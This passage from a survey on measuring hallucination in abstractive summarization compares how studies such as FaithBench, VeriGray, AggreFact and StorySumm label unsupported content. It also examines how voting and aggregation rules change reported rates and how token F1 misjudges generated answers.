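Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) agree in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In one of their examples, an XSum article about quotas for asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are missing from the article, but both are correct. Deleting them would make the summary harder to understand for readers who don't follow European politics, without making it more accurate.

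The strict rule counts the title and the first name as hallucinations because a reader cannot check them against the article or tell them apart from invented details. A true addition can also mislead readers about the document. If a summary of a witness statement adds the correct date of a meeting, it wrongly suggests that the witness gave the date.

Model results also support the strict rule. In the second round of checks by Maynez and colleagues, annotators confirmed as true only about one in nine of the hallucinated summaries from BERT, the best of the four models. A rule that allows true additions is useful only if someone can distinguish them from false ones.

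### How often the additions are true

Those figures are for whole summaries, whereas Cao and colleagues labelled individual entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers. Two authors and three graduate students labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART generated from XSum test articles. If the article did not entail an entity, they looked for evidence in sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search.

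| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hallucinated | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", which the article names |
| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", a location that the article lacks but that is correct |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley", an invented name for a café |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea", a man's home town, given as the site of a power station |

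Cao and colleagues write that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. This is true of the extrinsic ones (441 of 862, or 51%), but the share falls to 48% with the intrinsic ones included. Both figures are far higher than one in nine. Most of the difference probably comes from judging entities instead of whole summaries, although BART is also a newer model than the BERT-based one. The share may be slightly too low, because an entity counted as non-factual if the annotators found nothing to prove or disprove it. On the other hand, the method does not record when a summary names everyone correctly but gets the event wrong.

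This result gives both sides an argument. Removing every entity that the article does not support would lose about as many true details as it would remove false ones, but if these entities stay, readers can expect only about half of them to be true.

Cao and colleagues tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. For each entity, they compared the probability from a language model that sees only the rest of the summary with the probability from a second model that also sees the article. They expected the article to raise the probability of a false entity very little. A classifier using these two probabilities, and whether the entity appears in the article, found 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones. Of the entities it labelled as true additions, 61% were. This is better than guessing, but not accurate enough for a summariser to keep its additions unchecked.

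The same probabilities suggest that BART learned many of its true additions from XSum's training articles rather than from its general pretraining text. That would make these additions less reliable in summaries of later news, since a model that has learned to put "European Commission President" before "Juncker" may keep doing so after he has left office.

*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) used a similar division but had annotators mark any span of text, not just entities. Two experienced annotators read 600 summaries, half from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail, generated by BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser. They marked intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and "world knowledge", meaning content that the article does not cover but Wikipedia confirms.

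The guidelines illustrate this with an article about Khalil Dale, an aid worker who was kidnapped in Quetta and later killed. The summary says that "Islamist militants" killed him "in Pakistan". "Pakistan" is world knowledge because Wikipedia places Quetta there, while "Islamist militants" is an extrinsic error because neither the article nor Wikipedia supports it. Under the definitions of Maynez and colleagues, an annotator would have to decide whether a reader can infer Pakistan from Quetta, as with Portugal and Lisbon, but the world-knowledge label makes that decision unnecessary.

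Even excluding the true additions, 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. Some of the statements counted as errors may be true, since plenty of local news never reaches Wikipedia. Annotator agreement was also fairly low, with a kappa of 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.81 for Cao and colleagues. Marking free spans is probably harder than labelling preselected entities.

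Cao and Wang also found that models tend to assign lower probabilities to false additions than to true ones. In a summary about a match for "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney", BART gave a probability of 0.92 to "Wayne", which was true but not in the article, and 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", the wrong opponent.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set truth aside and ask only whether a source supports a statement. Their standard is called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, and its central test is:

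s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "according to P, s"

Here P is the source, or the relevant parts of it, and s is a statement that makes sense by itself. Many outputs must be expanded to meet this condition. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", came out, and a system replies "he was 25 years old". The statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. If the source gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968, the statement passes, even though the source never gives his age. AIS therefore allows arithmetic and other reasoning from the source.

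To apply the standard, annotators first read the output without the source and say whether they can understand it. If they can, they then see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the output. Hiding the source at first keeps them from using it to resolve unclear pronouns, as FRANK's crowdworkers seem to have done. The instructions also tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct, so an accurate summary of a false article passes, while a summary that silently corrects the article fails.

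The definition is difficult to apply because it does not specify what its "generic hearer", an idealised reader, knows. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of "The Fellowship of the Ring", "The Two Towers" and "The Return of the King" as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and ask whether it supports the statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in real annotators' culture and expertise will affect their judgements.

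They dealt with this by making the instructions strict. If a source says that the New York subway opened in 1904, "late 1904" counts as unsupported. A summary of a rugby report that calls Saracens "the Sarries" also counts as unsupported because the article does not use the nickname, even though an English rugby fan would easily recognize it.

Nine trained, full-time annotators in Hyderabad applied the standard to 200 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of several systems. Five annotators judged each summary, and the majority decided. Of the summaries they could understand, they judged 99.4% attributable for an extractive system, 97.8% for the pointer-generator and 87.2% for the abstractive model BigBird, but only 54.1% for the human-written references.

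One of those references says that Blackpool's football team is "bottom of the championship" and looks likely to be relegated. The article says only that the club expects to play in League One next season. A reader who knows that League One is the division below can infer the relegation, but not that the team is in last place. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the journalist assumed sports readers knew the standings. In the study by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail references scored 0.84 for faithfulness. The samples differed, but strict instructions probably account for part of the gap.

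Even trained annotators disagreed about what a generic hearer would accept. One system's answer stated that Ann Veneman had won an award, and the source described the award but called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators rejected the answer. Two of the authors judged 50 summaries and 50 answers themselves and tended to be stricter than the annotators, often because a source gave only a surname. For the summaries, the annotators' agreement on attribution was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

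AIS is thus strict about additions in practice, but Rashkin and colleagues say its users "still need to decide where to draw" the line between synthesised and copied text. The test also has only two outcomes, so annotators give the same label to a summary they reject for "the Sarries" and one they reject for an invented score.

### FaithBench and its benign hallucinations

FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark, has more labels. It contains 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), annotators labeled a hallucination "unwanted" if the article contradicted or did not support it, "benign" if the article lacked it but world knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear.

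Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that these definitions are too vague to apply consistently. FaithBench defines a benign hallucination as one "supported by world knowledge, common sense, or logical reasoning", so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. This definition combines several judgements. A statement that follows logically from the article is not a hallucination under the usual definition, and whether a reader welcomes an addition is separate from whether it is true. FaithBench defines "questionable" only as a case where the answer may depend on whom one asks.

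To support this criticism, Ding and colleagues relabelled several FaithBench sentences:

- An article says that this is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this. Ding and colleagues point out that a reader needs outside knowledge to get the year, exactly as with "2016" in the Goldsmith article.
- An article says that golfers made five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002. A summary says that one of them, Camilo Villegas, tied the record with his two. One of four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable, but it is simply wrong.
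- An article says that Turkey insists a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A summary changes this to "Syrian airspace". All the annotators called this unwanted, while Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because it depends on what "its" means.

The first two corrections are convincing, but the third is not. In a sentence about Turkey's claims, "its" most naturally means Turkey's, so the original annotators seem to have been right. Ding and colleagues chose these cases as examples of errors, so the cases do not show how common errors are in FaithBench.

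FaithBench is also a deliberately hard test for automatic detectors, because its makers chose articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that detectors often fail on it. With FaithJudge, the paper's own prompting method, a small Qwen-2.5 model reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful items, so guessing gives 50%. Scoring a detector that returns only two labels requires deciding how to treat FaithBench's benign and questionable cases, which reopens the dispute over true additions.

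### VeriGray and the green jacket

Ding and colleagues built their own benchmark, VeriGray, around more formal definitions. D is the source document, E is knowledge of the outside world, and s is a sentence of the summary. E excludes knowledge of the language itself, such as which words are synonyms. "D ⊨ s" means that the document entails the sentence, "⊭" means "does not entail", "¬s" is the negation of s, and "D ∪ E" is the document combined with outside knowledge.

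| Group | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and each event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D |
| Faithful | Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported |
| Unfaithful | Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Unfaithful | Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s |
| Not sure | Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s |
| Not sure | Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different labels |
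| – | No fact | s makes no factual claim |

In their main example, a news article says that Jack Nicklaus received a green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will see the summary as a paraphrase, but others will find no support for it in the article. The summary sentence is out-dependent because it follows from the article together with a fact about the tournament.

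This improves on the generic hearer because annotators only have to decide whether the document is enough by itself, not imagine what a typical reader knows. However, the out-dependent label covers two different cases. The green jacket requires outside knowledge to interpret something the source does say. Juncker's first name is a new fact that no interpretation of "Mr Juncker" would produce. D ∪ E entails any true statement about the world, even one unrelated to the article. A strict reader might well accept the green jacket and reject the new fact, but could not use the label to count how many there are of each.

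In practice, E also depends on what the annotators could find. They searched with Bing and had to cite a reliable page for each out-dependent sentence. A true statement they could not confirm would count as fabricated, much as in the study by Cao and colleagues.

VeriGray takes its articles and some of its summaries from FaithBench, without the labels, and adds new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Filtering left 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Across all models, 74% of sentences were faithful (61% explicitly and 13% implicitly supported) and 15% were unfaithful, most of them fabricated. Another 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

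How the "not sure" group is counted matters most for the better models. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were "not sure". Its hallucination rate is therefore 6% if true additions are acceptable and up to 22% if they are not. The 22% is an upper limit because the "not sure" group includes any ambiguous sentences, which may be faithful on one reading. Across all models, counting the "not sure" group as hallucinations raises the rate only from 15% to about 24%.

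These rates are per sentence, so they look low beside XSum's per-summary rates. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. If errors were independent, a five-sentence summary by GPT-5 would contain at least one unfaithful sentence about 27% of the time, and at least one unfaithful or "not sure" sentence about 71% of the time. Independence is a reasonable approximation, since Ding and colleagues found little sign that an unfaithful sentence makes the next one more likely to be unfaithful.

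The choice of rule does not always change the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had the fewest unfaithful sentences, at 3%. No model had more than 16% of its sentences in the "not sure" group, so Claude's rate under the strict rule is at most 19%, still below GPT-5's. Qwen3-8B had by far the most unfaithful sentences, at 32%.

These percentages should not be taken as typical of the models. The articles were chosen because detectors disagreed about summaries of them, and such articles may well be harder to summarise. The sample is also small. FaithBench's ten models and the three new ones would average about 160 sentences each, so GPT-5's 6% is probably only about ten sentences.

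One graduate student assigned the labels and a second reviewed them; both research language technology. The review probably catches mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree. That matters most here because the definitions are meant to remove ambiguity. Ding et al. also thank a colleague for correcting dozens of annotation errors.

### What detectors do with the grey zone

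For their main comparison of detectors, Ding and colleagues removed the "not sure" sentences and those without facts, and scored the rest as faithful or unfaithful. General language models prompted with the definitions did best:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unfaithful sentences found (%) | Share of its accusations that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
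| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Lynx 70B, trained to detect hallucinations | 66.1 | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained to check facts | 60.8 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4 | 21.3 | 90.1 |

Even with the disputed cases removed, the best detector missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. GPT-5's results may also somewhat overstate its accuracy. During annotation, Ding and colleagues ran five language models, including GPT-5, on the sentences outside the "not sure" group and reviewed a label whenever any model's output differed from it, so some labels may have shifted towards GPT-5's answers. The web pages GPT-5 could retrieve were also the ones the annotators had collected.

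Detectors were more useful when they could pass difficult sentences to a person. When GPT-5 with retrieval accepted only the sentences it classified as explicitly supported, it accepted more than 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of those accepted were hallucinated.

The same models rarely recognised out-dependent sentences and labelled most of them faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the detectors inadvertently use knowledge from their own training. Like the golf fan, a model trained on a lot of text about golf would treat six green jackets and six Masters titles as the same thing.

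## Studies that label the same summaries in different ways

Published hallucination rates usually come from different models, articles and definitions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them comes from the labelling. Several groups have labelled the same summaries more than once, or have calculated a second rate from the same annotators' marks. Any change in the rate then comes from how the summaries were labelled or how the rate was calculated.

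### One set of marks, two rates

Maynez and colleagues counted an average of 23.4% of summaries as faithful across their five sets of XSum summaries. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) converted the same annotations and five other datasets into a common format that labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. In this benchmark, only 10.2% of the XSum summaries are consistent.

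A likely cause of the gap is the voting rule. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, converted the same annotations for another benchmark by majority vote on whether the summary had any hallucination. They also got 10.2%, so Laban and colleagues probably used the same rule. Laban and colleagues also merged intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into one "inconsistent" label, but this does not explain the gap, because the 23.4% also leaves out summaries with either type.

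Suppose two annotators mark "2016" in the Goldsmith reference, and the third accepts it as an inference from "next year". The summary is then faithful under Maynez's rule but hallucinated under a majority vote. The same happens if all three annotators object to a summary but mark different words. No summary can go from hallucinated to faithful when the rule changes from Maynez's to a majority vote, because if all three annotators mark the same word, a majority has objected to the summary. This switch relabeled about 330 of the 2,500 summaries as hallucinated, using the same annotations.

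The best voting rule depends on whether it is worse to miss a hallucination or to wrongly flag a faithful summary. A stricter rule misses more hallucinations but wrongly flags fewer faithful summaries. Suppose that each of three annotators, working independently, notices a particular hallucination 60% of the time and wrongly objects to 10% of faithful summaries. A rule that requires all three to agree would catch the hallucination 22% of the time and wrongly flag 0.1% of faithful summaries. A majority vote would catch it 65% of the time and wrongly flag 3%, while a rule that accepts any single objection would catch it 94% of the time and wrongly flag 27%. The copy of the XSum annotations on Hugging Face identifies the annotator behind each mark, so other researchers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

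Converting ratings to binary labels causes similar problems. In the SummEval dataset, three experts rated each CNN/DailyMail summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with its article. The benchmarks by Honovich and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues both count a summary as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. Yet Honovich and colleagues list 81.6% of 1,600 summaries as consistent, while Laban and colleagues list 90.6% of 1,700. The extra 100 summaries cannot explain the difference, since they would raise the first rate to only 82.7% even if all of them were consistent. The two groups almost certainly processed the scores differently, although they describe the same rule.

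A conversion can also count errors that don't make a summary unfaithful. Laban and colleagues list only 6.6% of the summaries in the Polytope dataset as consistent, because they treat all five of its "accuracy" errors as inconsistencies. One of these is omission, but a summary can leave out something important and still be faithful. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) changed the conversion so that omissions no longer count as inconsistencies.

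### Summaries that two datasets label differently

Tang and colleagues merged nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact. While removing duplicates, they found 100 summaries with contradictory labels in different datasets. In 98 of these, the conflict was between FRANK and XSumFaith, the benchmark's name for Maynez's annotations.

FRANK originally had 1,000 XSum summaries, but none remain in AggreFact under FRANK's name. This suggests that nearly all were duplicates of summaries in XSumFaith. If so, the two datasets' labels differed on about one in ten. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because about nine in ten XSum summaries are labeled unfaithful in both datasets, so most of the matching labels are for unfaithful summaries.

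By a rough calculation, FRANK and XSumFaith each reject roughly half of the summaries that the other labels faithful. FRANK labels about 80 of its 1,000 XSum summaries faithful. If XSumFaith labels 10.2% of the same summaries faithful, or about 100, then the 98 conflicts leave only about 40 that both label faithful. Different definitions probably explain some of this, since FRANK also counts meaningless sentences as errors.

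The datasets also differ in the types of error they assign to a summary. Tang and colleagues converted the datasets' error types into a shared scheme, which separates intrinsic from extrinsic errors, and errors in noun phrases (roughly, who or what a sentence is about) from errors in predicates (roughly, what it says happened). For the same summaries, the proportions of these error types were very different in FRANK and XSumFaith, particularly for extrinsic noun phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors.

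Some of this difference comes from the conversion. Tang and colleagues found that FRANK's "entity" errors could be either intrinsic or extrinsic, but they counted them all as extrinsic. When they checked samples by hand, they also disagreed with some of the original annotators about which type an error was. A claim that most of a model's hallucinations are extrinsic therefore depends on the annotation scheme as well as the model.

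### Crowdworkers, freelancers and experts

SummEval also has consistency ratings from five crowdworkers per summary. The crowdworkers' and experts' scores were almost uncorrelated, and researchers who use the dataset normally discard the crowdworkers' scores. Adding crowdworkers can help if their mistakes are random. Laban and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Falke and colleagues as showing that high agreement can require as many as eight annotators, although most datasets use three.

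Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) compared several labelling procedures on the same summaries in *STORYSUMM*. They collected 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and had three language models summarise each one, which gave 96 summaries averaging 139 words. The summaries came from GPT and Claude models available between 2022 and 2024. Fiction is harder to check than news because whether a detail is accurate often depends on who is speaking or on something revealed later.

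Subbiah and colleagues first asked four crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and four freelancers on Upwork whether each summary was consistent with its story. They counted a summary as faithful if at least three of the four people in a group accepted it. By this rule, the crowdworkers rated 97% of the summaries faithful and the freelancers rated only 64% faithful. The researchers write that they rated 45% faithful themselves, but their detailed results give 55%, so 45% is probably the share they rated unfaithful.

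They then used three more elaborate procedures:

- **Sentence by sentence.** Three Upwork freelancers judged each sentence and explained any objection. A summary was unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Expert.** Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they all agreed.
- **Hybrid.** GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three other freelancers considered each suggestion before judging the summary.

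The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence found 35 unfaithful summaries. Subbiah and colleagues called 14 of these easy and 21 hard. In the easy cases, all three freelancers had rejected the same sentence. The experts and the hybrid procedure each caught 13 of the easy cases, but the experts caught 11 of the hard ones (52%) and the hybrid procedure caught 16 (76%). Both also flagged summaries that the freelancers had accepted.

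Subbiah and colleagues merged the results into a final set of labels. They labeled as unfaithful every summary that the sentence-by-sentence freelancers or the experts had rejected, and added those rejected in the hybrid procedure after checking the objections themselves. This produced 60 unfaithful summaries.

| Procedure | Rated faithful (%) | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 |
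|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 63.5 | 35 | 0 |
| Expert | 55 | 43 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 32 | 50 | 15 |
| Merged labels | 37.5 | 60 | 0 |

The zeros for the first two procedures follow from the study's design, because the researchers accepted all of their objections. The hybrid procedure found the most errors but also made the most false accusations, as one would expect if GPT-4's suggestions influenced the freelancers. In one story, Margaret Scott curses the narrator's father, "with me as the vessel". A summary calls the narrator, Hope, a victim of the curse. GPT-4 listed this as an inconsistency and the freelancers agreed, presumably because the father was the target. The researchers overruled them because the curse also ruins Hope's life.

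High agreement did not mean the labels were complete. The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence had a kappa of 0.85, high enough that researchers would normally treat their labels as correct, but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Annotators who overlook the same subtle error still agree with one another. The experts agreed much less before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.27, but found more of the unfaithful summaries. The gap between 97% and 37.5% is too large to ignore, although the exact percentages could easily change in another study, since this one had only 96 summaries and one small group of people for each procedure.

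### From a sentence rate to a summary rate

The StorySumm freelancers judged sentences, but the reported rate is for whole summaries. If a fraction r of sentences is unsupported and errors are independent, the share of n-sentence summaries with at least one unsupported sentence is:

summary rate = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

GPT-5's sentence rate of 6% in VeriGray corresponds to 27% of five-sentence summaries, but only 17% of three-sentence ones.

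Errors may not be independent, since one misreading of a document can cause several related mistakes. If 6% of the sentences in a set of five-sentence summaries are unsupported, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence could be anywhere from 6%, if the errors are concentrated in as few summaries as possible, to 30%, if no summary has more than one. Readers therefore can't calculate one rate exactly from a study that reports only the other.

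These calculations use the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. An annotator who gives a single verdict on a summary might be more lenient and accept it if at least half of its sentences are supported. Assuming independence again, the two rules give very different results:

| Sentences in summary | Unfaithful under the strict rule (%) | Unfaithful under the lenient rule (%) |
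|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.2 |

Longer summaries look worse under the strict rule and better under the lenient one, so annotators' judgments of whole summaries depend heavily on which rule they have in mind.

### Whether annotators average over sentences

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that annotators tend to be lenient. They suspect that people form an overall impression and accept summaries that are mostly right, because checking every sentence against a long document is tiring. They call this tendency averaging bias.

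To test for it, they had five language models act as judges, labelling each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. They combined the labels in two ways:

minimum = 1 if every sentence is labelled 1, otherwise 0

mean = sentences labelled 1 / all sentences

For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The researchers then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the human label for the whole summary. If annotators apply the strict rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum is identical to the human label, so their correlation is 1. The mean has a lower correlation, which is easy to calculate if each of n sentences is supported independently with probability p:

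correlation with the mean = √( n × pⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹) )

For three sentences and p = 0.9, this is 0.95. Strict annotators should therefore favour the minimum, but only slightly. A real judge's mistakes can reverse that order, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of a five-sentence summary by only 0.2. Zhang, Feng and Zhou worked out how many mistakes a judge could make before the test stopped working. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On their other two benchmarks, DiverSumm and HaluEval, any error rate below 50% was acceptable under their assumptions.

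The AggreFact-CNN benchmark contains 1,017 CNN/DailyMail summaries, and AggreFact-Other contains 644 texts of about two sentences each, mostly answers and individual claims. DiverSumm has 563 longer summaries of reports, scientific papers, meetings and news, and HaluEval has 20,000 summaries. The table gives the correlation with the human label, first for the minimum and then for the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
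|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other benchmarks. Zhang, Feng and Zhou conclude that the human labels contain measurable averaging bias.

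The HaluEval result isn't evidence about annotators, because nobody judged these summaries, though the large gaps and huge sample make it look like the strongest result. HaluEval asked ChatGPT to write false summaries and labelled them unfaithful, and it labelled the CNN/DailyMail references faithful. If a reference contains an unsupported sentence, its label is wrong because HaluEval assumed that references are faithful, not because a reader averaged.

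An annotator checked a sample of 61 sentences from AggreFact-Other and found that 33 were fragments or otherwise too unclear to label. On this dataset, the maximum sentence score, which accepts a text if even one sentence is supported, did better than both the minimum and the mean for two of the judges. Annotators are unlikely to use such a rule, so the sentence splitting may be causing this result.

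On AggreFact-CNN, the differences are at most 0.02, and the margins of error on the correlations are 0.07 to 0.10. Zhang, Feng and Zhou write that every judge's error rate was safely below the 17.5% limit, but this is true only of the point estimates. These come from 25 summaries per benchmark, and the appendix shows confidence intervals with upper ends between 22% and 26% on AggreFact-CNN. The researchers respond to the small differences with a simulation in which 60% of the labels on this benchmark follow the lenient rule. The mean still beats the minimum by only 0.03, so a small difference neither rules out averaging nor establishes it.

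Many of the labels are also derived from annotations of parts of a summary rather than from overall judgements. In AggreFact-CNN, 618 of the 1,017 summaries come from CLIFF, FRANK and Polytope, whose annotators marked words, spans or sentences. AggreFact converted these marks into labels for whole summaries. In DiverSumm, the labels of 293 of the 563 summaries are based on the percentage of sentences that annotators found consistent. A fairer test would use only summaries that annotators judged as a whole, such as those in SummEval.

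The researchers' manual check is more convincing. They looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, then compared the sentences flagged by all five with the source.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five judges flagged (%) | Flagged sentences that were really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40 | 22 of 28 |
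| DiverSumm | 7 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14 | 24 of 27 |

One such summary claims that Leicester City's football team won consecutive matches against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supports only the win over West Brom. Some other cases are less serious. The researchers count "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news" as unfaithful, although it is left over from the web page and is hardly a claim. The check shows that some labels are wrong, but it affects at most 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN. There may be more errors that some of the judges missed.

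Zhang, Feng and Zhou also repeated the test within sentences, using two datasets that suit their hypothesis better because annotators had judged each sentence as a whole. A language model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the mean beat the minimum in all ten comparisons. All five judges flagged a claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and found real errors in four and five of them, respectively. If those small samples are representative, roughly 5% of the sentences labelled faithful were not. The confirmed errors include a wrong resolution number and a vote described as unanimous when the source only says that "the ayes have it".

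Even there, averaging is only one possible explanation. Annotators who apply the strict rule but sometimes overlook an error are more likely to reject a summary with four errors than one with a single error, because they have more chances to notice one. So their labels, too, would follow the mean more closely than strict labels should. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to ask annotators about the error afterwards. Someone who overlooked it would presumably change the label, while someone who was averaging would say it was too minor to matter.

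### Mistakes and real ambiguity

If an annotator misses something and changes the label when someone points it out, the label was a mistake. If careful annotators have seen the same evidence and still disagree, either the case is ambiguous or the instructions don't say which reading to use.

One StorySumm summary says that Jane forces Margot to throw tracking devices out of a car window. In the story, Margot gathers the devices and Jane, the narrator, throws them, so the summary is clearly wrong, though the error is easy to miss. Another summary describes "a small terrier named Tomorrow". In that story, a girl tells a stray dog "I'll see you tomorrow", and the dog decides this is his name. The experts labeled the summary unfaithful because readers can tell that the dog has misunderstood. But the story is told from the dog's point of view, and nobody else in it seems to have given him a name,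 so accepting the summary also seems reasonable.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, estimated how many labels are wrong in four datasets, including the majority-vote version of Maynez's annotations. They took 160 of these XSum items and combined the verdicts of four language models on each. The combined verdict differed from the original label for 63 items. Two of the researchers then judged those items without seeing either label, and agreed with the models on 27 of them, or 16.9% of the sample. The true error rate may be higher, because they did not recheck the 97 items on which the combined verdict matched the original label.

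These 27 labels may not all be annotators' mistakes. Some may come from the conversion to a majority vote, and others may reflect different views about what a reader can infer, as with "Portugal" and "President Obama". Nahum and colleagues' experts tried to resolve their disagreements through discussion, but agreement between two people doesn't show that a third person's reading is mistaken.

Mistakes and ambiguity need different remedies. Additional annotators, sentence-by-sentence checking and suggestions from a language model can all uncover mistakes. They do little for ambiguous cases, where another vote mostly shows which reading is more popular. Clearer instructions or a separate label, as in VeriGray, work better for these. Tang and colleagues corrected all 100 of AggreFact's conflicting labels using their own judgement. This gives each summary the single label a benchmark needs, but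 hides whether the earlier annotators made a mistake or really disagreed.

### What a reported rate needs to state

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **The source.** Annotators need to see the same text that the model saw. The makers of a dataset called QAGS restored the opening sentence that XSum removes, which can make an unsupported detail supported.
- **The treatment of outside knowledge.** Readers need to know whether true additions and ordinary inferences count as hallucinations.
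- **The unit and its length.** A rate per sentence should come with the number of sentences per summary, and preferably with the rate per summary too.
- **The annotators and their procedure.** This includes who they were, how they were trained, whether they checked each sentence, and whether they saw suggestions from a model.
- **Both aggregation rules.** One combines the annotators' votes and the other combines sentences or spans into a verdict on the summary.
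- **The disagreements.** Agreement scores should be for the same unit as the rate, and publishing the individual labels lets others recalculate it.

In 76.6% of the 2,500 one-sentence XSum summaries in Maynez's annotations, three trained annotators all marked at least one word in common as unsupported by the article with its opening sentence removed. They marked unsupported words whether or not they were true. The shorter claim that "77% of XSum summaries are hallucinated" leaves out most of these details.

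## Human checks of word-matching scores for generated answers

Several groups have compared word-matching scores for answers with human verdicts. The scores agree fairly well with the verdicts when answers are copied from a passage, and much less well when a model writes the answers in sentences.

Two correct SQuAD answers tend to share their main words because both are copied from the same paragraph. A generated answer can use different words and be any length.

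Suppose a question asks how many people voted in a party's primary, and the reference is "9,227 votes":

| Answer | Correct? | Words, without articles | Shared with reference | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A total of 9,227 people voted in the primary" | Yes | 7 | "9,227" | 2 × 1 / (7 + 2) = 0.22 |
| "9,272 votes" | No | 2 | "votes" | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50 |

Exact match gives both answers 0. Token F1 is higher for the wrong one because "votes" counts as much as the number, and the correct answer's extra words lower its score. A bare "9,227" would get 0.67, three times the score of the full sentence.

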